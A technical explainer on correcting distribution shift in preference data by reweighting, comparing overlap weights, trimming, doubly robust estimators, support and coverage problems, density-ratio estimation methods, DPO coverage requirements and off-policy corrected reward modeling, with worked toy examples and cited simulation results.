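Researchers who use the relative density ratio usually still want an answer for the original target and accept some bias, while those who use overlap weights want an answer for the overlap population, in which examples count most if they could easily have come from either group. In the toy dataset, weighting the source by $e$ gives 39% coding, 39% fiction and 22% medical prompts, and weighting the target by $1-e$ gives exactly the same mix. A developer who trains with overlap weights but tests on the unweighted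 target, which is half medical, is testing on a different population from the one the weights represent.

Overlap weights are also more sensitive than ordinary weights to the relative sizes of the two pooled groups. If the developer pools the 100 toy pairs with 1,000 target prompts instead of 100, the overlap weights become 0.77, 0.91 and 0.98. These are so nearly equal that the estimated rate is 68%, close to the uncorrected 69%, so adding unlabelled target data has removed most of the correction. The developer can avoid this by giving the two groups equal total weight before fitting the propensity model.

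The name "overlap weights" can also mislead, because the tutorial by Liu and colleagues uses it for weights that target the effect on the treated as well. Those weights leave the treated group unweighted and give untreated people a weight of $e^2$. For the five pairs, they have an ESS of 2.7 instead of 3.9. Liu and colleagues warn that when overlap is severely limited, the answer for any overlap population may be far from the answer for the original one.

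### Dropping the examples with poor overlap

Trimming gives a weight of zero to examples with extreme scores and keeps the usual weights for the rest. Crump, Hotz, Imbens and Mitnik (2009) derived the cutoffs that minimize the variance of an estimated average treatment effect, and found that keeping scores between 0.1 and 0.9 was a good approximation. *Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores* (Yang and Ding, 2017) suggests removing only scores close to 1 when estimating an effect on the treated, which corresponds to reweighting source pairs. In a pool with equal numbers of source and target pairs, a score of 0.9 means a weight of 9, so removing scores above 0.9 drops the pair with a weight of 50 and keeps the other four.

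The developer must then also drop target examples with scores above 0.9 and report what share of the target they made up. In the earlier example where 1,000 draws usually missed 90% of the target, trimming would discard that 90%. Kang and Schafer advise against removing the heaviest examples because those examples hold the best information about the missing people. Likewise, the pair with a weight of 50 is the one most typical of the target.

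Trimming makes the most sense when someone can describe the remaining population in words. Yang and Ding give the example of a chemotherapy that doctors never use for stage I breast cancer. Researchers can exclude those patients and say their results apply to stages II to IV. A description like "responses with a propensity score below 0.9" is much less informative, and a slightly different score model would define a different set. Yang and Ding therefore replace the sharp cutoff with a smooth curve, so that a small change in an estimated score no longer moves an example fully in or out of the sample. This slightly lowered the variance in their simulations, but it did not help when the scores were wrong. In one case where both the score and outcome models were wrong, the true value was 5.96 and all the estimates averaged about 9.

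### Which trimming threshold works best?

Zhou, Matsouaka and Thomas (2020), in *Propensity score weighting under limited overlap and model misspecification*, compared thresholds on 1,000 simulated datasets of 2,000 people each. The treatment effect varied from person to person, so each method had a different correct answer. The table shows their results for poor overlap and a correct score model. The last column combines the spread of each method's estimates with their average distance from 1.17, the effect in the whole population.

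| Method | Correct answer for its own target | Error for its own target | Error for the original target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighting | 1.17 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Trimming at 0.05 and 0.95 | 1.29 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Trimming at 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.39 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Trimming at 0.15 and 0.85 | 1.47 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Overlap weights | 1.38 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

Zhou and colleagues favor a threshold of 0.1. In this table 0.15 has a slightly lower error, but 0.1 did slightly better under poor overlap in a second set of simulations. When error is measured against the original target instead, the order of the thresholds reverses and the lightest trimming is best. Every method in the table still beats ordinary weighting on that target. A developer who doesn't want to change the target may therefore still reasonably trim, but should trim lightly and report the bias.

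Trimming does not always reduce variance. In their real data on smoking and birth weight among 157,988 first-time Black mothers in North Carolina, many mothers had scores near 0. Trimming at 0.1 removed 83% of the mothers and raised the standard error from 7 grams to 11. It also changed the estimated effect of smoking from −118 grams to −154. Overlap weights gave an estimate of −130 grams with a standard error of 6.

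Liu and colleagues generally consider thresholds between 0.05 and 0.2, but acknowledge there are no clear quantitative criteria for choosing one. In their simulations with poor overlap, 95% intervals for the trimmed and overlap populations had about the right coverage when the score model was correct. When the score model was wrong, most intervals did not have the right coverage, whatever the method.

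The 0.9 cutoff depends on the pool in the same way that overlap weights do. With 1,000 target prompts in the pool, the fiction and medical prompts in the toy dataset both score above 0.9. The rule would therefore discard 80% of the target, even though no weight exceeds 5.

### Diagnostics belong on the raw weights

| Remedy | New weights | ESS | Weight on the last pair | Effective target, up to a constant |
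|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 50 | 1.15 | 93% | $p_T$ |
| Truncation at $\sqrt{n}$ × mean | 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 24 | 1.32 | 87% | $\min(p_T,\,24\,p_S)$ |
| Truncation at 10 | 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 10 | 1.78 | 73% | $\min(p_T,\,10\,p_S)$ |
| Pareto smoothing | Too few weights to fit a tail | – | – | – |
| Tempering, $\lambda = 1/2$ | 0.45, 0.71, 1, 1.41, 7.07 | 2.11 | 66% | $\sqrt{p_S\,p_T}$ |
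| Relative ratio, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.22, 0.53, 1, 1.82, 8.47 | 1.90 | 70% | $p_S\,p_T/(0.1\,p_T + 0.9\,p_S)$ |
| Relative ratio, $\alpha = 1/2$, or overlap weights | 0.33, 0.67, 1, 1.33, 1.96 | 3.90 | 37% | $p_S\,p_T/(p_S + p_T)$ |
| Trimming above a score of 0.9 | 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 0 | 2.59 | 0% | $p_T$ where $w \le 9$ |

Every remedy that applies raises the ESS, but none adds a label. Truncation, tempering and the relative density ratio keep the weights in the same order but shrink larger weights by a larger factor, which can never lower the ESS. In the extreme case, tempering with $\lambda = 0$ gives the maximum ESS of 5 but does not correct the data.

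The estimate can get worse even when the ESS rises. Capping the toy dataset's weights at 2 raises the ESS from 35 to 64 and lowers the standard error from about 8 percentage points to 6. But the cap also adds 8 points of bias, so the typical total error rises to about 10.

Developers should therefore compute the ESS, the largest share, the mean weight and k-hat on the raw weights. Vehtari and colleagues, for example, fit k-hat before they smooth the weights. The ESS of the modified weights is still a rough guide to the random error of the modified estimate, but it is not evidence that the correction was sound. If someone chose $\lambda$ to reach a certain ESS, reaching it provides no information about the data.

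Unlike the ESS, covariate balance measures how much of the gap between source and target remains. The developer should check it on both sets of weights. With the cap of 2, medical prompts have 29% of the weight instead of the target 50%, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations.

### Adding a model of the outcome

Instead of relying on weights alone, a developer can train a model $\hat m(x)$ to predict the outcome from an example's features, average its predictions over unlabelled target examples, and use weighted source labels to correct its errors:

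$$\hat g_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j \in \text{target}} \hat m(x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{source}} \hat w_i\,\big\{g_i - \hat m(x_i)\big\}$$

This estimator is doubly robust, meaning that it converges to the right answer if either the outcome model or the weights are correct. The correction that Xia, Xia and colleagues use for biased AI labels has a similar form, and researchers have also developed doubly robust versions of preference optimization. The reason it works is clearest from the bias. If $m$ is the true average outcome and $w$ the true density ratio, then for fixed models

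$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}_S\big[(\hat w - w)\,(m - \hat m)\big]$$

The bias is zero if either factor is zero everywhere, and small if both are small. If weights are off by 10% and predictions by 5 percentage points, the bias is at most half a point. But if one source example in 1,000 gets a weight of 2,000 when the right weight is 20, the same 5-point prediction error on those examples adds about 10 points of bias.

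An extreme weight can also distort an estimate that uses an outcome model, as the five weights show. Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance that the longer response wins in each pair, and the longer response does win in the pair with a weight of 50. That pair alone adds 50 × (1 − 0.6) / 5 = 4 to the estimate, which pushes the estimated win rate above 400%. Dividing by the total weight instead of $n$ reduces the pair's contribution to 0.37, but the correction still depends almost entirely on that pair's label.

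### When both models are slightly wrong

Kang and Schafer designed their simulated survey to test the claim that double robustness gives an analyst two chances to be nearly right. The analyst's incorrect outcome model looked good, explaining 81% of the variance in a typical sample. Fitted values from the incorrect outcome and score models each had a correlation of about 0.9 with fitted values from the correct versions. When at least one model was correct, the doubly robust estimator did well, with a root-mean-square error between 1.2 and 1.8 in samples of 1,000. When both were wrong, it did far worse than either method it combines.

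| Method, with wrong models | Error, samples of 200 | Error, samples of 1,000 | Median error, samples of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model only | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Weighting only | 8.4 | 12.1 | 2.8 |
| Doubly robust | 13.0 | 157 | 5.3 |

A few samples with enormous weights account for most of the 157, but the median error was also the worst of the three. More data made the results worse because larger samples more often included someone with a tiny estimated score.

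Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, objected that the example was unusually favorable to the outcome model. The true variables explained all but 1/195 of the outcome's variance, and the wrong linear model happened to extrapolate well to nonrespondents. When they repeated the simulation with the nonrespondents' outcomes visible and the respondents' outcomes hidden, the outcome model alone did worse than all the doubly robust estimators they considered. An analyst with real data usually can't tell which of these situations applies, because there are too few examples in the region that matters.

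They also showed that the form of the estimator matters. One alternative is to fit the outcome model with the weights and then average its predictions over the whole population. With an intercept and a standard regression model, the weighted residuals sum to zero, so the correction term disappears and the estimator is still doubly robust. If the outcome model is a logistic regression, the result also has to lie between 0 and 1. In their rerun of the original simulation with both models wrong, this version had an error of 3.3, compared with 84 for the standard one and 1.7 for the unweighted outcome model. (The standard estimator's error was 84 in their run and 157 in Kang and Schafer's, which suggests that even 1,000 repetitions are too few to measure it.)

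Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, describe two schools of thought, one based on likelihood and the other on weighting. The two sides of this exchange mostly agree about extreme weights. Robins and colleagues say that no estimator is guaranteed to work well in that setting, and note that Robins and Wang warned about this in 2000. They recommend either not estimating the average or reporting how it changes across different score and outcome models. For preference data, this means that an outcome model is a good addition when the weights are moderate, but does not justify accepting weights that have already failed the diagnostics.

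### Changing the source

Collecting new labels is the only remedy that adds information about the target. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the labelled pairs comes from the target and the rest from the old source. The density of the combined data is $\alpha\,p_T + (1-\alpha)\,p_S$, so the correct weight is exactly the relative density ratio $r_\alpha$, which is biased when the developer has only the old data. Adding five new pairs from the target to the original five would correctly reduce the weight of 50 to 1.96.

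No weight can then exceed $1/\alpha$, and the usable fraction of the data is at least $\alpha$. In the example where 1,000 source draws were equivalent to about an eighth of one target example, replacing 100 of them with target draws would make the 1,000 pairs equivalent to about 111 target examples. Most of that gain comes from the new pairs, since almost none of the remaining source pairs fall where the target distribution puts most of its probability.

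A developer who knows where the large weights are can do better by collecting labels only there. Adding 40 medical pairs to the toy dataset lowers the largest weight from 5 to 1.4 and raises the ESS from 35 to 115. The ESS rises by more than 40 because coding and fiction pairs were already plentiful and only the shortage of medical pairs was keeping the ESS low.

If the old source model never writes a certain kind of answer, which Matsouaka and Zhou would call a structural violation, the developer needs another model or human writers to supply such answers for labeling. If different raters label the new pairs, their labels may differ from the old ones for reasons unrelated to the text, and no density ratio over texts will correct that.

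## What if synthetic responses lie outside human-written support?

To avoid paying for new labels, a developer may reweight a large set of labelled human-written pairs to represent synthetic ones, but this can work only for synthetic responses that resemble something people write. Suppose one in six of the model's responses is unlike anything people write, perhaps because it has headings, a bold summary and a closing offer of further help. If the two responses in a pair are independent, about 30% of synthetic pairs contain at least one such response. Reweighting cannot represent these pairs, because the human-written data contains no similar pairs to upweight.

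The same answers do not bias the estimate in the opposite direction, where the labelled pairs are synthetic and the target is human writing. That 30% of pairs get a weight of zero, so the developer has paid for some useless labels. If the two distributions otherwise match, the rest get a weight of about 1.4. The estimate can still be biased if the target includes human writing that models never produce, such as a curt one-line reply or a rambling personal story, so good coverage in one direction is no evidence of good coverage in the other.

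### Positive probability is not coverage

A language model gives every permitted response some probability because its last step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, and exponentials are always positive. In theory, then, synthetic data covers every human target.

A nonzero probability under the source is little help in a finite dataset. Suppose a human answer contains 20 word choices that each have a 20% chance among people and a 1% chance in the model. The density ratio is 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶. The problem is that the answer is so much less probable under the source (the model) than under the target (people). Low probability alone is not a problem, since any particular long response is very improbable even under the model that wrote it.

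Density ratios can be huge even when the average divergence is small. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that a policy's density ratio to its reference model can be finite everywhere and still be exponentially large for some responses. If the policy gives one response a probability of 10%, and its KL divergence from the reference is only 1, the ratio for that response can be about $e^{10}$, or 22,000.

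Estimated ratios tend to hide the problem because they can fall far short of the true ratio where the source density is close to zero. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) notes that this can happen even with one-dimensional normal distributions, which overlap everywhere in theory. If their standard deviations are 1 and their means are 8 apart, the true ratio at the center of the target is $e^{32}$, or about 8 × 10¹³. Samples from the two distributions hardly overlap, so they give almost no information about whether the ratio is a thousand or a trillion. A developer should treat a region as uncovered if the dataset has too few examples from it to estimate anything.

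### How wrong could the answer be?

For a quantity between 0 and 1, such as a win rate, it is possible to say how much the uncovered part could matter. Let $u$ be the uncovered share of the target and $\bar g$ the average over the covered part. Then

$$(1-u)\,\bar g \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_T[g] \;\le\; (1-u)\,\bar g + u$$

Suppose 30% of the target pairs are uncovered, and raters choose the longer response in 60% of the rest. The covered pairs contribute 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 to the overall rate, and the uncovered pairs contribute between 0 and 0.3. The overall rate is therefore between 42% and 72%. More source labels would reduce the random error in the 60%, but the interval would still be 30 points wide.

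Each of the usual estimators gives one point in this interval. The self-normalized estimate is 60%, which is right if raters prefer the longer response as often in uncovered pairs as in covered ones. The plain weighted estimate is 42%, which is right if the longer response loses every uncovered comparison.

A wide interval can still be enough to make a decision. The longer response wins more than half of all comparisons unless it wins fewer than 27% of the uncovered ones, and a developer may have good reason to think it wins more than that. If its win rate on uncovered comparisons is between 40% and 80%, its overall rate is between 54% and 66%. If the uncovered share were below one sixth, the overall rate would be above 50% whatever the win rate on uncovered comparisons.

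Training losses are harder to bound, because the reward-model loss has no upper limit. If the developer caps the score gap between two responses at 5, the loss on a pair is at most about 5, so a 30% uncovered share could add as much as 1.5 to the average loss. Predicting 50% for every pair gives a loss of only 0.69, so this bound is too loose to be very useful.

### What bandit researchers do without support

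Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, studied the same problem in recommender systems and voice assistants. In a contextual bandit, a system receives a context, chooses an action and observes a reward for that action only. For preference data, the context would be a prompt and the action a response. To evaluate a new policy from old logs, researchers weight each logged reward by the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's, which is the same kind of weight Rhee used for stroke patients.

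If the old policy never chose some actions, the weighted estimate leaves out exactly the reward that the new policy would earn from them. This is equivalent to giving those actions a reward of 0, which makes the estimate too low if their rewards are positive and too high if they are negative. In one example, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy earns −0.1 and a bad one earns −0.7. If the bad policy spends 60% of its time on unsupported actions that earn −1, the estimate leaves out −0.6 and scores the bad policy at −0.1, the same as the good one, even with unlimited data.

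The same thing can happen when a developer trains a policy to maximize a weighted win rate, as in the second method of Xia, Xia and colleagues, if no AI judge scores the uncovered responses. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, uncovered responses count as losses, so training doesn't push the policy toward them. If a win scores 0 and a loss scores −1, uncovered responses count as wins, and the policy can raise its score by writing responses that no rater has judged.

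Sachdeva and colleagues compared three remedies on simulated logs made from an image-classification dataset and a credit-card fraud dataset. They created the gaps by setting every probability below 1% to zero.

Forbidding unsupported actions removed the bias but performed poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best action. Filling in rewards with an outcome model worked well, especially inside a doubly robust estimator, but accuracy dropped substantially when they hid some of the input features from that model. They recommend limiting how much probability the new policy can put on unsupported actions. This approach needs no outcome model, and it still performed well when they shifted the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, which badly hurt ordinary weighting.

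To enforce that limit, they estimate the uncovered share as 1 minus the mean weight, because the uncovered share and the expected mean weight add up to 1. Their guarantee for this estimate depends on the smallest probability the old policy gave to any supported action. If that probability is 0.01, estimating the uncovered share to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million logged actions. Whole responses can have probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which makes the guarantee useless for them. A developer would have to estimate the uncovered share from unlabelled target responses instead, for example by checking how typical each one is of the source data.

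Limiting the policy is also an option only when there is a policy to train. If the target is a fixed set of synthetic responses, the remaining options are to extrapolate, report the bounds or collect labels. In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) take the last option, trying only the actions missing from the log and relying on the old data for the rest. Adding only medical pairs to the toy dataset followed the same logic.

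### When the classifier is too good

All of this assumes the developer knows the density ratio, but for human writing they have to estimate it from samples. The classifier that gives propensity scores can also estimate the ratio, though its estimates are least reliable when source and target are easy to tell apart.

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. They found that classifier-based ratio estimates became severely inaccurate once the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats. (Logarithms are natural throughout, so divergence is measured in nats.) At 20 nats, a typical target example is about 485 million times more probable under the target than under the source.

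In their simplest demonstration, the target and source are both normal distributions centered at zero, but the target has a standard deviation of one millionth and the source has a standard deviation of 1. Even with 10,000 samples from each, the estimate was far off. Neither misspecification nor poor optimization could explain the error, because the classifier had the right functional form and a single parameter, which they searched over directly.

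Nearly all target samples are within 0.000003 of zero, while the closest of 10,000 source samples is typically about 0.0001 away. A classifier with its boundary anywhere between these distances is almost perfect, so its loss hardly depends on where the boundary is. The estimated density ratio does depend on the boundary, and there are no samples in the gap to determine the correct one. In the experiment, the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

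For text, it doesn't take a large difference to reach 20 nats. A divergence of 0.05 nats per token gets there in 400 tokens.

### Repairs from 2020 to 2026

The remedy in Rhodes and colleagues is to build a chain of intermediate datasets that gradually turn the target into the source. A classifier estimates the ratio between each dataset and the next, and the product of these ratios is the one the developer wants:

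$$\frac{p_T}{p_S} = \frac{p_T}{p_1}\cdot\frac{p_1}{p_2}\cdots\frac{p_m}{p_S}$$

In the example with the narrow target, this method gave a better estimate from 100 samples than a single classifier did from 100,000. It also accurately estimated divergences as large as 80 nats between 320-dimensional normal distributions. For discrete data, the method builds the intermediate datasets by taking some parts of each example from one distribution and the rest from the other. With free text, that would mean joining half of a human answer to half of a synthetic one, and a classifier could probably detect the join.

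Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, showed that the chain can fail because each classifier learns from two neighboring datasets, but the product uses its output on examples from the far ends. In a one-dimensional test, every classifier was accurate on its own training distribution but wrong on the source and target, so the product was wrong too. They instead train one classifier to distinguish the source, the target and several auxiliary distributions that overlap with both. The log density ratio is then the difference between two of its outputs.

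Later methods replace the chain with a continuous path. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this up to 68 times faster by computing the sum along the path analytically, but its theory assumes that the density stays above some fixed positive number everywhere, which excludes uncovered regions. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (Antipov, Palma and colleagues, 2026) follows both densities along one path from data to noise and assumes that they have the same support.

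Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, first estimate the bounded relative density ratio $r_\alpha$, then truncate it and convert it back:

$$w = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,r_\alpha}{1-\alpha\,r_\alpha}$$

Converting the relative ratio to a weight is very sensitive to error when the weight is large. With $\alpha = 1/2$, a relative ratio of 1.96 means a weight of 49, and 1.98 means a weight of 99, so a 1% error in the ratio roughly doubles the weight. The truncation limits the effect of such errors. The proofs also assume that the weights have a finite moment of order above 2, so their variance is finite.

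Most tests of these methods use normal distributions, images or cell data. Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few tests on text in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*. They reduced encyclopedia articles to 64 numbers each, fitted generative models whose densities they could compute, and compared estimates of the average log ratio with the known answer. Typical divergences ranged from 0.8 to 19 nats. The error was usually smaller when the training data included samples from the distribution they averaged over.

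They also prove that, for any choice of path, a confidence interval for this average has a minimum width that grows with the divergence. They acknowledge that the bound is weak. For a divergence of 19 nats and 10,000 samples, it is about 0.004 nats, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out accurate estimates. Still, as *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) observes, when two distributions are far apart, samples from one contain little information about the other.

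Even a perfect ratio would not make the correction reliable, because reweighting would still need too many labels. Chatterjee and Diaconis estimate that a weighted average needs about $e^D$ labelled examples when the KL divergence is $D$ nats. At 20 nats, where the simple classifier fails, that is about 485 million labels. Better estimators are therefore mainly useful for measuring how far apart the source and target are, and for avoiding a crude classifier's error when the divergence is moderate.

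### What a high AUC reveals

A classifier's accuracy can still show how little two distributions overlap. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random target example higher than a random source example. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

*Decoding the AI Pen*, a survey of methods for detecting AI-generated text, includes a bound that Sadasivan and colleagues derived to argue that detection must fail as models improve. As *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) gives it,

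$$\text{AUC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

where TV is the total variation distance, or 1 minus the probability mass that the two distributions share. The shared mass is $\sum_z \min(p_S(z), p_T(z))$. Rearranging the bound gives

$$\text{shared mass} \le \sqrt{2\,(1-\text{AUC})}$$

If a classifier separates synthetic from human-written responses with an AUC of 0.9, the two distributions can share at most 45% of their mass. The limit falls to 14% at an AUC of 0.99 and 4.5% at 0.999. Apart from sampling error in the AUC, these limits hold for any classifier, because a better one could only lower them. A low AUC doesn't prove overlap, because the classifier may be bad.

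However, the shared mass doesn't determine whether reweighting will work, because it is the same in both directions. The table shows three hypothetical cases in which the best possible classifier has an AUC of 0.99.

| Source and target | Shared mass | Target covered | Weights | Mean weight | Usable fraction by the ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source has 50 equally common styles; target is one of them | 2% | 100% | 50 on 2% of examples, 0 on the rest | 1 | 2% |
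| Source is one style; target has 50, including that one | 2% | 2% | 0.02 on every example | 0.02 | 100% |
| 14% of each is identical; the rest has nothing in common | 14% | 14% | 1 on 14% of examples, 0 on the rest | 0.14 | 14% |

When the target is one of the source's 50 styles, reweighting works if there is enough data. Of 100,000 labelled pairs, 2,000 are in the right style, and the correction amounts to keeping those and discarding the rest. If the source and target are swapped, the source misses 98% of the target, yet the ESS is at its maximum. Reweighting fails even in the case with the most shared mass, because the source still misses 86% of the target.

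A model might write like a narrow group of people, and human-written pairs could then be reweighted to represent synthetic ones. If it instead writes in a way that no person does, the correction would fail. The AUC could be 0.99 in either case, so the developer needs to look at individual scores on held-out data. If many human responses score as high as typical synthetic ones, the model's style is probably somewhere in the human data. If hardly any do, it probably isn't, at least not often enough to be useful.

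A published detection score is a poor substitute for this check, because separability depends on the model, the prompts and especially the amount of text. Longer responses are easier to detect and harder to reweight. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the total variation distance between human and machine text approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. The generalizability index $\sum_z\sqrt{p_S(z)\,p_T(z)}$, from the earlier discussion of schools, is an upper bound on the shared mass, and it multiplies across independent pieces of text. If the index is 0.9 for single sentences and the sentences are independent, the two distributions share at most about 12% of their mass for 20-sentence responses and about 0.5% for 50-sentence responses.

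### Healthy ratios over a few features

A developer might instead compute the density ratio over a few features of the text, such as length and topic. *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) builds the ratio from low-dimensional projections to make estimation feasible in high dimensions. Weights based on a few features often look far better than weights for the whole text, and the reason can be good or bad.

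Srivastava and colleagues point out that an invertible map leaves the density ratio at every point unchanged. A transformation that keeps all the information therefore can't bring the distributions closer. Overlap can improve only if the transformation discards information, as summarizing an article in 64 numbers does.

The earlier result that a summary's weight is the average of the full-text weights required the source to cover the target. Without that condition, the average is

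$$\mathbb{E}_S[w \mid r] = c(r)\,\frac{p_T(r)}{p_S(r)}$$

where $c(r)$ is the covered share of target examples with summary $r$. A developer who uses $p_T(r)/p_S(r)$ leaves out $c(r)$, and so assumes that raters treat uncovered texts like covered texts with the same features.

Suppose half of the human-written pairs and three quarters of the synthetic pairs are long. Weighting by length gives long human-written pairs a weight of 1.5 and short ones 0.5. These weights pass every check, with a mean of 1 and a usable fraction of 80%. But if all the long synthetic answers are bulleted lists and no human-written answers are, the correct full-text weight on the long human-written pairs is zero, and 75% of the target is uncovered. Without an assumption about how raters react to bulleted lists, the bounds on a win rate would be 75 points wide.

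This assumption may be reasonable for an average win rate if raters hardly notice the layout. It is less safe for training, because the reward model may respond to bullet points even if raters don't, as with the quotation marks earlier. A developer can test the assumption by collecting labels on 200 of the long synthetic pairs, which would give their win rate with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, enough to reveal a large difference from the long human pairs. Without these labels, the developer is relying on an outcome model, even if the weights show no problems.

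### Why DPO needs broad coverage

Coverage matters even without reweighting. DPO trains a policy on a fixed set of comparisons, but the trained policy may produce responses unlike any in that set. Song and colleagues show how this can go wrong in an example with three possible responses, where the reference model produces only the first two.

The DPO loss depends only on how the policy's probabilities for the two compared responses have changed relative to each other. If training lowers both by the same factor and moves the difference to a third response that the reference model never writes, the loss stays the same, whether the third response ends up with 1% of the probability or 99%. Song and colleagues make the much stronger assumption that the policy's implied rewards for the two compared responses are nearly correct in absolute terms. Even so, if both rewards are too low by 0.01 and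 the penalty strength $\beta$ is 0.1, 9.5% of the probability can move to the third response. This makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite, and therefore also the penalty in the RLHF objective.

It has been proven that DPO can guarantee good performance only under global coverage, which requires the density ratio to the reference model to stay below some constant $C$ for every policy the training could consider. Under this condition, the gap to the best policy is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the implied rewards on the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that, in practice, the DPO loss has no explicit gradient that would make high-reward responses more likely if the comparisons contain none.

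Online RLHF needs less coverage because it samples from the policy during training and penalizes the divergence on those samples. With rewards between $-R$ and $R$, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed $2R/\beta$, so only policies within that distance need coverage. But for $R = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that limit is 100 nats, and density ratios within it can be extremely large. So the theorem doesn't establish that online RLHF is safe with realistic settings, even though it shows that the two methods have different requirements.

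Song and colleagues also tested a compromise that adds a divergence penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples to the DPO loss. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%, but this gain is less certain because the standard deviation across three runs was about 2.5 points. Like the policy limit for bandits, the penalty makes the model less likely to move into uncovered regions but gives no information about which responses there are good.

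### Learning about responses that are not in the data

DPO can sometimes find the best response even though no comparison includes it. Song and colleagues give an example in which three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a policy's log-probabilities are linear in these features. The log-probability therefore changes by the same amount from the third response to the second as from the second to the first. Suppose the data compares only the second and third, and raters prefer the second 73% of the time, which is a reward gap of 1. If the policy starts with equal probabilities and $\beta$ is 1, DPO gives the three responses final probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Only the first response gains probability, and the second loses some although it won most of its comparisons.

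This is the right result if the true reward is also linear in the features. But if the first response takes the same quality too far, by being so thorough that nobody wants to read it, DPO will promote a bad answer just as strongly. The outcome depends on whether the model's structure matches what raters want, as in the example from Gopalan and colleagues, where DPO lowered the average reward.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) also defines coverage through features. Its coefficient measures how much more the features vary in some direction under the ideal policy than under the policy that supplied the responses. This coefficient is never larger than the maximum density ratio and can be far smaller, so a dataset may be informative even when whole-text weights would be useless. The theory assumes that the ideal policy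 is linear in known features, a strong assumption for a real language model.

They prove that for some problems, any method that learns only from a fixed dataset needs a number of labels proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$ to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, where $C$ is now this feature-level coefficient. If the developer collects new comparisons from the updated policy after each round of DPO, about $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels are enough. For an error of 0.01, that is $10{,}000C$ labels with a fixed dataset and $4.6C$ with new comparisons, ignoring constants. Fewer labels are needed because each update brings the policy closer to the ideal one, which improves the coverage of the next batch of responses. In their experiments on language models, DPO with fresh responses also outperformed DPO on a fixed dataset.

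However, the first batch still comes from the original policy, and the proof requires every batch to be larger than a threshold set by $C$. If the original policy almost never generates the responses that matter, and no shared features connect them to the ones it does generate, the proof requires a first batch too large to collect.

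## What has reweighting achieved in reward modeling and preference optimization?

Collecting new comparisons after every policy update is expensive, so several groups have tried to reuse the old ones by reweighting them. Most report higher win rates than standard training. These methods usually change several things at once, so a gain is evidence that the weights helped only if the researchers also ran the same procedure with every weight set to 1.

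### Correcting the reward model as the policy moves

Ackermann and colleagues call their method off-policy corrected reward modeling. It starts with ordinary RLHF using proximal policy optimization (PPO). After 100,000 training samples, the developer retrains the reward model on the original labels, multiplying each pair's loss by two density ratios described earlier. This weighting should make the new reward model most accurate on the responses the policy now generates. The developer then continues RLHF with the new reward model.

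The method needs the starting policy to cover the current one, which softmax outputs guarantee only in the formal sense discussed earlier. The paper also proves an error bound. If no weight exceeds $W$ and no loss exceeds $C$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the loss on the new policy's responses is above the best achievable by at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

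where $N$ is the number of pairs and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how flexible the reward model is. The whole bound is proportional to the largest weight. With the paper's 278,496 pairs, losses capped at 5 and 95% confidence, the second term alone is about $0.026\,W$. It passes 0.69, the loss from predicting 50% for every pair, once $W$ reaches 27. For pairs of 200-token responses from two closely matched models, the largest weight in a dataset of that size would typically be around 1,000. The bound is a worst case, so raw weights might still work, but it gives no reason to expect that they will.

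The experiments used a strong reward model instead of people to label the training pairs and judge the results. The table gives percentage win rates against reference answers. "Two stages" means the developer retrained the reward model once, and "three stages" means twice.

| Task and starting model | DPO | WPO | PPO | Corrected, two stages | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 47.0 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
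| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 71.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
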